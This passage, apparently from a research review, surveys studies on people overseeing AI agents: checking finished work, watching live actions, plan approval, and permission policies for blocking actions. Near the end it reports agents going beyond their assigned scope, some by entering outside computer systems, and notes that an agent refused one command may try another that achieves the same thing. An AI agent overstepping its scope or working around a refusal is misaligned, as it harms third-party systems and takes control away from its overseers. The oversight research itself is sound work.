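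Later studies suggest that checking the work afterwards is difficult too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people reviewed agents' work. They ran tests and looked at outputs, but often in ways that would not expose a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, though their success in finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that users who checked an agent's record of actions had trouble with assumptions built into the work, and that their own idea of a correct answer could change along the way.

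Watching the agent has its own drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. The usual split screen divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they became less aware of the manipulation. Some were also frustrated when the agent chose among several valid options without asking them.

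Asking at the right moments may work better than asking once. In a controlled experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a review just before the agent carries out a plan. If the plan leaves an important choice open, the agent must ask the user before doing any work that depends on the answer. A second review, before the final report, covers problems and changes along the way. Under this proposal, the assistant in the Japan task should have asked about the itinerary.

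If the scaffold does not enforce a plan, approving it mainly lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent does any damage. Approval also leaves a record to compare with the log, but it does not bind the agent to the plan's steps. If the scaffold enforces the plan, the user can predict which steps it will assign and in what order, but the result still depends on whether the plan was right and how the model carries out each step.

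Neither arrangement necessarily limits what the agent can do within a step. During 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned scope, in some cases by entering outside computer systems. A scaffold that blocks certain actions lets people predict what the agent will not do, whatever path it improvises, as long as the block works.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways to decide which of an agent's actions to block: approval of every action, review by a model, and rules that users write beforehand. The test included 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The reviewing model allowed eight and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. This is a good result on a small, scripted set, but the user could still approve any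 of those seven.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may be doing so out of fatigue rather than because they want the actions. It also recommends separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out an entire approach. This matters for an agent that improvises, because if the user refuses only one command, the agent may look for another that does the same thing.
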